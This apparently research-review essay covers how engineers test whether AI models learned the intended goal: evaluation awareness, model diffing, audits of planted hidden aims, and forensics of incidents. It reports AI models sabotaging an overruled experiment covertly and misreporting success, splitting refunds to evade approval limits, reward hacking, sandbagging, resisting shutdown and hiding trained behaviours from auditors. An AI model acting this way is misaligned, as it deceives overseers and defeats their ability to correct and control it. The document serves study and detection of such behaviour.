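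The first situation separates solving tickets from closing them, and the second reveals the habit. An assistant that keeps working on a closed ticket may still have closing as one of its reasons, just as Alice would still have wanted the tax deduction. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every combination of reasons is impractical. When an agent in CoinRun ran past a coin placed right in front of it, they concluded only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

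The test can also give a misleading answer. A user gave GPT-4 French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it translated them into English. When he added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. By the behavioural definition, the model had intended to teach him to make explosives, since it stopped once he said he already knew. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may instead have failed to recognise what the text was about until the user named it, or that the mention of C-4 may have led it to put more weight on avoiding harm and less on being helpful.

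The added sentence did two things at once, because it secured the outcome and also named the explosive. A control could have separated these effects, for example by having the user mention C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. The support engineers face the same problem if they tell the assistant "this ticket is already closed", since it could reasonably take that as an instruction to stop. It would be better to change the ticket's status in the software and leave the conversation as it was. Failure to adapt is ambiguous too, as the assistant may simply not have looked at the status. (Changing the prompt can also help to explain a bad action that has already happened, which is a separate use.)

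### When the system recognises the test

All these tests are valid only if the system behaves as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, can make the model behave differently and is now the main limit on what behavioural tests can establish.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the developer's own report on testing the model), quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), gives one indication of how often the suspicion matters. Investigators used readouts of the model's internal activity to look for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. They connected such signs to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. But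 cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

The effect on the odds can be large. Suppose the alternative to the intended reading is "solve the problem if this looks like a test, and otherwise just close the ticket". If an assistant with this reading recognises half the test cases, it does the right thing in 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 10% = 52.5% of the test cases. A pass then multiplies the odds of the intended reading by only 0.95/0.525, or about 1.8.

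| Share of test cases the assistant recognises | Factor per pass | Odds after three passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 | 857 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 5.9 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 to 1 |

In the last row, both readings predict the same behaviour in every test, so adding test cases can't distinguish them.

Experiments suggest that awareness of being tested changes behaviour, but not always in the same way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. The work covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

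The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an older experiment that supports the same conclusion. Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become more prominent during alignment training, some of which were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) also warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

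*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the findings above suggest that tests make models look better than they are. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. In a further experiment, telling the agent that it was being tested made no significant difference to its success rate, but naming the correct objective and naming a wrong one shifted the rate substantially in opposite directions.

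A model's belief about a test's purpose therefore seems to matter more than whether it suspects a test. That may also explain peralice's result, because the added line stated that the benchmark measures behaviour. It also means a failed test can mislead. A support assistant that thinks the customer with two orders is a test of generosity might pay a refund it would have refused a real customer.

Engineers can check for this by running each distinguishing case in several versions, such as one with no added line, one with a line naming the real objective, and one with a line naming a wrong objective. If the assistant's behaviour changes between versions, the result of the plain version is a poor guide to real use. Unchanged behaviour is only mildly reassuring, because an assistant that already suspects a test in the plain version learns little from the added line.

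A test can also be made nearly identical to real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The new models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

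It also badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. It predicted 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real environment, such as tools that didn't behave as they would in real use. Detecting rare failures also takes a lot of data. They set out to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 0.003% of cases. By the same arithmetic as for the 300 tickets, ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 100,000 cases without a failure.

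The support company can combine replay with distinguishing cases by searching last year's tickets for ones where the readings diverge, cutting each off just before staff replied, and letting the assistant continue. A real message from a customer who had forgotten her second order will look less like a test than one an engineer invented. The assistant also needs a copy of the billing records as they stood that day, or it may fail because the order it looks up isn't there.

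Real failures are another good source of test cases. After incidents with a model it was using internally, OpenAI built tests from the failures it had observed. It argues that such tests should match real tasks in kind and length. Improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. A company with a new assistant has no record of failures yet, but it can build tests from its staff's worst mistakes.

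Engineers can't be sure that the assistant treats a replayed ticket like a live one without comparing its behaviour on both, and they have no live tickets to compare before release. The support company can address this by releasing the assistant in stages. The assistant first handles a small share of live tickets, with a person approving every refund and account change, and the engineers mark its work against the expectations they wrote for the test cases. If it does worse on live tickets than on comparable test cases, they should trust the live result and keep the approvals in place.

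## Looking for the learned task in the model and its training data

Even a staged release reveals a wrong aim only when a customer happens to send a ticket that exposes it, which could take months. The support company's engineers don't have to wait for that. They have a copy of the assistant from before its training on tickets, they have the training data, and they can ask the assistant what it has learned. (They can also read its chain of thought, but that mainly helps to explain a particular incident.)

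To test such methods, researchers deliberately train a particular aim or habit into a model, then check whether an investigator who hasn't been told about it can find it. Most of the success rates below come from these models, which may be easier to investigate than models that picked up a wrong aim by accident.

### Comparing the model before and after training

As a language model reads, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token. If training has given the model a strong new tendency, its activations may change even on text that has nothing to do with that tendency. In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this into a method with four steps:

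1. Run the original model and the trained model on the same 10,000 passages of web text, and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the trained model's, and average the differences over all the passages. This leaves the part of the change that doesn't depend on the topic.
3. Translate the average difference into words by inserting it into the model's activations while the model continues a simple repeating pattern, and noting which tokens it predicts.
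4. Add an enlarged version of the difference to the trained model's activations while it answers 20 everyday requests, and read the answers. Researchers call this steering.

One of the test models had learned to favour cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Step 3 produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In step 4, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist led to an offer of "a cozy cat coffee".

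The researchers gave these results to an investigating agent based on GPT-5, which could also send a few prompts to both models. The agent then had to describe what the training had been about, and another model graded the description from 1 to 5. They repeated this for 33 models with planted facts, habits or faults.

| What the agent could use | Found the broad aim (grade 2 or higher) | Found specific details (grade 4 or higher) |
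|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

The method seems to work because each model's training examples share a theme, and a model can predict such examples better by keeping the theme active all the time. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference from the activations, the models got worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

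This also explains where the method fails. When the training data contained as much ordinary web text as themed material, the agents' average grade fell to 2 or below. The method might likewise find no readable trace of a wrong aim in a support assistant trained on many kinds of ticket.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) got better results on mixed data by comparing the models' outputs. Before a model chooses the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The researchers run both models on about 1,000 ordinary passages, list the 100 tokens whose scores training raised most at each position, and count how often each token is listed. This can reveal a token that has become more likely but is still too unlikely for the model to write. The method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture they tried, up to two parts ordinary text to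 one part themed material. If "closed" ranked high for the support assistant and "solved" did not, the engineers would have a good reason to investigate.

### Finding the features behind a fault

Comparing two models shows what training changed, but the largest change may be unrelated to the fault the engineers care about. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method from OpenAI that starts from the fault and needs only the faulty model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, typically two million in this paper. Many of these features correspond to recognisable ideas.

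The researchers collect prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. For each feature, they estimate how much less likely an answer would have been if the feature had stayed at its average level:

δ = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *d* is the feature's direction, *a* is the activations at one token of the prompt, and *ā* is the average activations over many prompts. The gradient *g* measures how quickly the answer's loss changes as the activations change, and a higher loss means a less likely answer.

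Suppose a feature is 2 units above its average, and each unit lowers the loss of the bad answer by 0.3 and raises the loss of the good answer by 0.1. The feature scores 0.6 for the bad answer and −0.2 for the good one. The difference is 0.8, so the feature has multiplied the ratio of the bad answer's probability to the good one's by about e^0.8, or 2.2. The formula is approximate because it assumes the effect is proportional to the feature's strength, but it avoids running the model again for each of the two million features.

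Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and on another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. They then steered models with the 100 highest-scoring features and, for comparison, with the 100 features whose activations differed most between a faulty and a sound model. More of the highest-scoring features changed the behaviour.

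The same feature ranked first in both cases. It was most active on heated political writing, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. An engineer looking only at the answers would probably have treated these as unrelated faults. But someone has to notice a fault before using this method to explain it, and finding a feature associated with provocative writing does not yet explain what the model is trying to do.

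### Predicting faults from the training data

Researchers can look for warning signs in the training data before there is a trained model to examine. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) sets the task of estimating the probability that training a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure, such as sycophancy, clearly more common. To find the right answers, the researchers trained 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure with multiple-choice questions. This gave them more than 5,000 forecasting questions.

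The forecaster uses logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, to turn four numbers into a probability. For the first, an agent reads a sample of the dataset and reports any harmful patterns, and another model uses the report to score how strongly the data promote the failure in question. The second is the highest such score for any failure, included because training on a narrow flaw often has broad effects. The third is how often this failure emerged in earlier training runs, and the fourth is how often the model showed it before training.

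The researchers tested the forecaster on datasets it had not seen and on the five most capable models, which they had also held back. Its AUROC was 0.801, meaning that it gave a case that led to the failure a higher probability than one that didn't about 80% of the time. Leading models did much worse when simply asked for a forecast, and the best scored 0.653. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time, no better than guessing.

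In practice, a given dataset usually doesn't cause a given failure. In the original test cases, it did so about 22% of the time. If the forecaster is equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases, then out of every 100 cases it will correctly flag about 15 of the 22 harmful ones, but also wrongly flag about 24 of the 78 harmless ones. Only about two in five warnings would be right. That is good enough for choosing which data to inspect more closely, but not for rejecting or approving a dataset automatically.

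Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious conversations from UltraChat, a real training set. The resulting models gave fewer misaligned answers to the multiple-choice questions, but a longer audit of GPT-4.1 in open-ended conversations showed no clear benefit. All the experiments used supervised training on datasets of 1,000 examples, so the support company could try the method on its staff transcripts. There is no evidence yet that it works for reinforcement learning with a point per ticket.

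### Tracing a fault to particular examples

When a fault appears, engineers can search for the training examples that caused it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) does this for OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training data and versions from intermediate stages. In one stage, the developers trained the model on 378,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

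During this stage, the smaller OLMo 2 model developed a behaviour that nobody had planted. It had previously refused requests such as writing a message that spreads false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused these requests on their own, but it was much more likely to comply if they included a formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words".

The researchers took 150 such requests and subtracted the activations for the earlier model's refusals from those for the later model's harmful answers. They also subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one in every training pair. If the two differences pointed in a similar direction, the pair had probably encouraged the behaviour. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or sexually explicit request and the rejected answer refused it.

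Similarity doesn't prove that these pairs caused the fault, so the researchers changed the data and trained the model again.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 models that had written the answers | 84% |

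Swapping the labels also slightly reduced the model's maths score. The success of the swap suggests that many labels were the wrong way round. The data were inconsistent too, since in other pairs the preferred response was a refusal of a similar request. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 for having a language model judge them.

This method also needs a known fault to start from. Goodfire tried grouping similar training pairs and test prompts without naming a behaviour in advance. This revealed that the model had become more willing to answer harmful requests, but Goodfire doesn't claim that it would have revealed the role of formatting. Tracing is better at finding bad examples than missing ones, so it wouldn't have fixed the CoinRun agent.

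### Asking the model what it has learned

The easiest method is to ask the model about itself. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, both of which can cause broader misbehaviour. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were and had the models rate themselves, for example by choosing between "harmless" and "harmful" or giving a number. The models saw no examples of their own behaviour.

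The self-ratings rose after the bad training and fell after the repair. Across 15 models, their correlation with measured harm was 0.79. But the self-ratings improved more than the behaviour did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14 after the repair, while measured harm fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The gap came mainly from the two smaller models. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the repair worked.

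Vaugrante and colleagues caution that the models may have learned to rate themselves as misaligned without any introspection. They also warn that a deceptive model could misreport itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) similarly argues that accurate self-reports alone often can't establish introspection. It proposes looking for evidence that a model's decisions and its reports about them share an internal computation.

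A more demanding test gave much worse results. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would misbehave, make mistakes or give in to pressure in various situations, then compared the predictions with measured rates.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
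| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, when asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, when asked about themselves | 0.35 |

The last two rows also come from models that had seen the exact questions. So the models' answers seem to reflect general knowledge of AI assistants, with no special knowledge of themselves. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

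These findings are compatible because Vaugrante and colleagues made large changes to a model and asked for an overall rating, while Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a model would go wrong. The engineers should investigate if the support assistant suddenly rates itself as dishonest after a training run, but they learn very little if it says that it would never close an unsolved ticket.

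Training can make self-descriptions more useful. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. The add-on also works on copies with behaviours that weren't in its training. Its main weakness is that it often reports behaviours from its training that the model doesn't have.

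### Audits of planted aims

In 2025, Anthropic ran an exercise that became a template for later tests. Researchers there gave a model 52 false beliefs about reward models, such as that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense. They trained the model to exploit these supposed biases and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three identified the aim.

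Other researchers have since tried newer methods on an open copy of that model. Kocher and colleagues' list of boosted tokens included "chocolate" and pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The model admitted to 16 of the behaviours with Shenoy and colleagues' add-on, compared with 2 without it, but never stated the aim behind them, which was to score well with reward models. An auditor could therefore learn many facts about a model's habits and still not know its learned task.

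AuditBench makes such exercises repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. All then had further training, in a weaker or stronger form, to stop them from admitting to the behaviour. The agent investigates a model, submits ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and succeeds if any is right.

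With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. In the most useful additional tool, a second model wrote many openings for the target model to continue as plain text instead of chat. This tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for their add-on.

Tools that examine a model's internals did less well overall, though they sometimes made a large difference. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But tools could also mislead the agent. When it steered models towards honesty, they often reported faults they didn't have, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

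How a model was trained mattered at least as much as which tools the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% of the time on models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training.

At these rates, a clean audit proves little. Suppose the engineers think there is a 50% chance that their assistant has a hidden aim. If an audit would find such an aim 22% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance only to 44%. If it would find the aim 58% of the time, the chance falls to 30%. Real audits raise false alarms, which makes a clean result even less informative. In AuditBench, an agent can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, and the engineers would have to check all ten.

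### Are planted aims easier to find?

Researchers usually plant an aim with a short burst of training on a single theme, whereas a developer's training covers thousands of subjects. Sceptics argue that this makes planted aims unrealistically easy to find. Minder and colleagues' own results support the objection, since their method detected few or no traces of ordinary chat training. They warn against treating models with planted aims as stand-ins for more broadly trained ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also found that a method based on differences in the models' weights worked very well on AuditBench models trained on documents, but barely helped on those trained on conversations.

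But planted aims aren't always easy to find. Kocher and colleagues recount a 2025 exercise with models trained to hide some of their abilities, in which the investigators classified only one of five correctly. Test models can also be made more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that they should reliably show the planted behaviour, keep their general abilities, and have natural-looking outputs and activations.

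The best reply to the objection is to find faults that nobody planted, as Goodfire did with OLMo 2. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) provide another example in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They assume that a model with a hidden behaviour needs less training to show it openly. They train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour while updating only a small share of the trainable parameters, then divide the resulting score by the score from updating all of them.

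Kane and colleagues tried this on an open Qwen model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Only a large automated search had found prompts that trigger these claims, and it had found none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, false claims about code reached 64% of their full-training level, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. An auditor can therefore detect a natural behaviour without knowing what triggers it, but has to guess the behaviour first. The researchers haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

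In both cases, the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for. There is some evidence that auditors can also discover behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also found unplanned ones in Claude 4, such as a tendency to drift into a "spiritual bliss" state. But the agent found these by talking to the model, not by examining its internals or training data, so the objection remains strong for methods that look for traces of training on a single theme.

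To measure the problem for its own assistant, the support company can train one copy with the old reward of one point per closed ticket and another with the corrected reward, using the full variety of tickets for both. Auditors then examine the two copies without knowing which is which. If the auditors can't tell the copies apart, the company shouldn't be reassured when they find nothing wrong with the assistant it plans to release.

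## Telling misunderstanding from disregard of instructions

Some months after release, the support company lets its assistant pay refunds by itself, but a person must approve any refund over £100. The manager then sees in the log that the assistant paid a customer the £270 she was owed in three refunds of £90. The assistant may have misunderstood the limit, thinking that it applied to each payment separately. Or it may have disregarded the limit, splitting the refund to avoid waiting for approval even though it knew the manager wanted to check a sum like this.

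The manager can probably correct a misunderstanding by adding that the limit covers everything the company owes a customer. If the assistant already knew this, the extra sentence gives it no new information, and she would need a safeguard that doesn't depend on its cooperation, such as payment software that adds up the refunds.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes the same point with the example of an AI company whose model deletes code that monitors it. If the model did this out of confusion, perhaps while trying to make a program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough. But a model that meant to escape monitoring would find a way around the filter. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, likewise argue that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises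 the harm and proceeds.

If an AI system is disregarding its instructions and engineers think it misunderstood them, they will keep rewriting the instructions while the behaviour continues. If the system only misunderstood and engineers report that it disregarded its instructions, people will be slower to believe their next report.

### Suspicious actions and their causes

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, researchers planted fake defamatory claims about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's web search results, and the model responded by making up results. This looked like deception on its developer's behalf, but the model had taken the planted text for an attack, and it had been trained to ignore such attacks. In another, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly in a maths test after reading what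 would happen to models that scored too well, often because it read that passage as an instruction to score low.

The list is meant to show that innocent explanations exist, so we can't use it to estimate how often suspicious actions are innocent. Some of the explanations also aren't especially innocent. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview acted too aggressively because its drive to complete the user's task outweighed the risk. If it knew the user would object, that was disregard, even though it was trying to help.

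In other cases, misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. Lynch and colleagues put Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated AI company, where it had objected to an experiment and the project leader had overruled it. In one run, the model reasoned that if it openly cancelled the experiment, the team would just restart it, so it had to act "subtly". It secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported a routine success, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions. The leader's decision was clear, and the model acted covertly because it expected the team to object. It intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs, but Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produce such failures, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

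### From a hypothesis to a test

Most incidents fall between these extremes, and researchers have begun to develop methods for investigating them, called model forensics. *Model Incrimination* sets out a protocol and tries it in six simulated environments. The investigators read the chain of thought and list possible reasons for the action. They use each reason to predict what the model would do if one detail of the prompt or environment were different. They then change that detail, run the model many times, and compare how often the action occurs.

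Investigators get their hypotheses from the chain of thought, but it can't show which is right because it may omit or misstate the real reason. They can't look up the true answer afterwards, so they rely on several independent experiments that support the same explanation.

For the split refund, the predictions might look like this:

| Change | If the assistant misread the limit | If it wanted to avoid the wait |
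|---|---|---|
| State that the limit covers the total owed to a customer | It stops splitting refunds | It may continue, or find another way to avoid asking |
| Cut the wait for approval from a day to a minute | It splits just as often | It splits less often |
| Ask a fresh copy whether another assistant may split a £270 refund | It often answers yes | It answers no |
| Have it write the manager's daily summary | It reports the three payments like any others | It may leave them out |

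The engineers can run these tests only if they can recreate the incident, much as they replayed old tickets before release. If the assistant contacted an outside service, such as a bank, they may have to simulate the service's replies.

It's hard to change only one thing. Telling the assistant that approval takes a minute also reminds it that approval exists, and the reminder alone might reduce the splitting. A control could mention approval without changing the wait.

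One cause of a model's behavior can also mask the effect of another. *Why did my model do that* reports an example with Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. While improving an email asking investors for money, the model discovered that the firm's main client, in Myanmar, used the firm's product for mass surveillance. It disclosed this in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35%, and only removing several factors together lowered it to about 3%. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself but did once other reasons for disclosure were removed, so an investigator who tested the country alone would have wrongly dismissed it as a cause.

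The same experiment shows why a model's stated reasons aren't enough. Kimi K2.5 gave many reasons for disclosing the surveillance, but the one it cited most often wasn't the one with the largest measured effect. It disclosed the surveillance in 88% of runs when writing to the firm's board, 23% when writing to a regulator and 11% when writing to landlords. A model acting purely on ethical grounds should have disclosed it to all of them at similar rates. The rate followed the reader's financial stake more closely than the reader's power to stop the surveillance.

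### A model that avoided tedious work

The most instructive case for the support company involves an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking. In *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, researchers asked it to add an automatic check for a certain kind of programming error to a software library, and then to save a small file. The library already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the save. Kimi could either fix them all or violate its instructions by using a workaround, which it did in 13% of runs.

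In its chain of thought, Kimi often wrote that fixing the errors "would be a lot of work" and sometimes argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. This suggested that it was avoiding effort, but it might also have believed that it wasn't supposed to touch the old errors.

If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should have used workarounds less often when there was less to fix. The workaround rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. They also described the situation in the third person and asked Kimi what should be done. If Kimi had misread the task, it should have sometimes answered that the errors should stay, but it never did.

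These results make a simple misreading unlikely, but the third-person question shows only that a model can judge the situation correctly when asked, not that it made this judgement while working. Lynch and colleagues met the same problem with GPT-5.5, which helped a fictional company founder send investors a misleading figure. In another run, the model refused because it recognised that the figure would mislead them. In the run where it helped, it never wrote that it was concealing anything, so it may not have recognised that the figure was misleading.

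The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would catch it. If Kimi were trying to hide the workaround, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after a workaround than after honest work, but it never showed this pattern.

They concluded that Kimi did tend to avoid effort, but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, by which they mean knowingly going against what the user wanted. They added that they could easily be wrong. Kimi might have suspected a test or failed to grasp what the choice of review meant. It might also have been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up.

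That last possibility matters because disregard doesn't require concealment. An employee who openly skips a dull job has still ignored the instruction. Kimi's remark that its approach was more proper than the user's suggests that, in at least some runs, it had noticed a difference between the two. The evidence therefore fits mild, open disregard better than the researchers' cautious verdict might suggest, but it doesn't rule out that Kimi expected the user to agree.

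*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* found a much clearer example of openness in a newer model, Kimi K3. When a test contradicted the written specification, Kimi K3 broke the specification to pass the test in 83 of 120 attempts. In 70 of those 83, it explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the specification in all 120 attempts and never explained the conflict. The two models' programs may have the same fault, but Kimi K3 would usually tell the team about it.

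Engineers who copy this method need more runs than they might expect. Suppose the support assistant splits 13 of 100 large refunds, and 6 of 100 after a change. The standard error of the difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* runs each, is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ).

The standard error here is 4.1 percentage points. The observed difference of 7 points is only 1.7 times as large, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 runs each and the same rates, the standard error would fall to 2.1 points, and chance would be a poor explanation.

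### Asking the model, and telling it not to cheat

For most of the history of reward hacking, nobody had to ask whether a system was disregarding its instructions. As METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* pointed out in June 2025, the agent that drove its boat in circles had no general knowledge of what people mean by a race, so it couldn't have known it was doing anything wrong. Language models have that knowledge, and METR tested whether OpenAI's o3 was using it.

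METR asked o3 whether its plan to exploit the scoring of one programming task fitted what the user intended, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks where it had exploited the scoring, it reliably answered that it had done what the user intended. These answers suggest that the same model can disregard the user's intent on one task and misunderstand it on another. They also show that the question didn't simply push o3 towards "no".

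METR then made the instructions clearer. Asking o3 to solve a task in the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most of the 20 runs for each wording. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to exploit the scoring in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledged that this scenario was still somewhat contrived, and o3 may have recognized that.

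An answer given after the fact doesn't prove what a model was thinking when it acted, but OpenAI also provided some evidence from the time of the action. It ran METR's detector over 2,752 earlier requests and shared the 15 most suspicious chains of thought, which contained reasoning about exploiting the scoring, much like the explanations in o3's visible output. Since o3 also persisted when METR told it not to cheat, misunderstanding is a poor explanation for its behavior on that task. METR also raised the possibility that models treat such tests as a game in which finding unconventional solutions is part of the challenge.

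METR also left one task out of its count because it couldn't tell what had happened. The task allowed only a few programming operations, and models often used forbidden ones. The models might have learned that doing so is rewarded, or they might have forgotten the rule. Forgetting is easy to mistake for disregard, because a model that has lost track of a rule may still recite it correctly when asked.

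As a description of models, these findings are now mainly of historical interest. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, one sentence about priorities stopped all seven models from cheating, whereas similar requests barely affected o3. But the newer models show a different gap between what they say and what they do. Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, and Gemini 3.6 Flash chose one only twice. Both cheated in most or all of their actual attempts, so an engineer who had only asked them what they would do would have been badly misled.

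### The dispute over shutdown

Researchers agree on much of the evidence about how models respond to shutdown but disagree about its importance. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report Palisade Research's experiments with thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. The models had a simple task that a shutdown would interrupt. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

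The instruction's strength, clarity and position all affected how likely models were to obey it. Surprisingly, they were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* recounts how Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, examined a similar set-up with a series of maths problems and traced the behaviour to confusion about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When they only warned Gemini 2.5 Pro that a shutdown might come and told it to allow this, the model complied at once in 84% of runs. When they added that this instruction took precedence over all others, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It did the same when they told it that a newer model would replace it, and when the shutdown came after the problems were finished. With the clarified instructions,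 OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini didn't resist in 500 runs either.

A thousand runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Even so, a model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted at least sometimes when the researchers threatened to replace it. In many of the earlier failures, the model's reasoning had included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

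Palisade replied that it had never attributed the behaviour to a general wish to survive, and agreed that the models were largely trying to complete their task. It disputed how well the remedy worked, because the same statement of precedence hadn't eliminated resistance in every model it tested. It also pointed out that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes a particular behaviour.

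Other critics objected that a better prompt doesn't remove the model's tendency to work around obstacles. A model that works around a shutdown to finish its task may treat other obstacles the same way, and nobody can list every obstacle in a prompt. Defenders of the Google DeepMind result answered that being able to set limits in plain words is itself valuable. If a model reliably puts those limits ahead of its task, people can still control it, whereas a model with a fixed aim of its own would resist whatever they wrote.

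The disagreement is about whether a general rule would work as well as a specific one. "Do what the user really wants" would cover every conflict, while "Allowing a shutdown comes first" settles only one. But the general rule works only if the model can work out what the user wants in a strange situation, which it had already failed to do.

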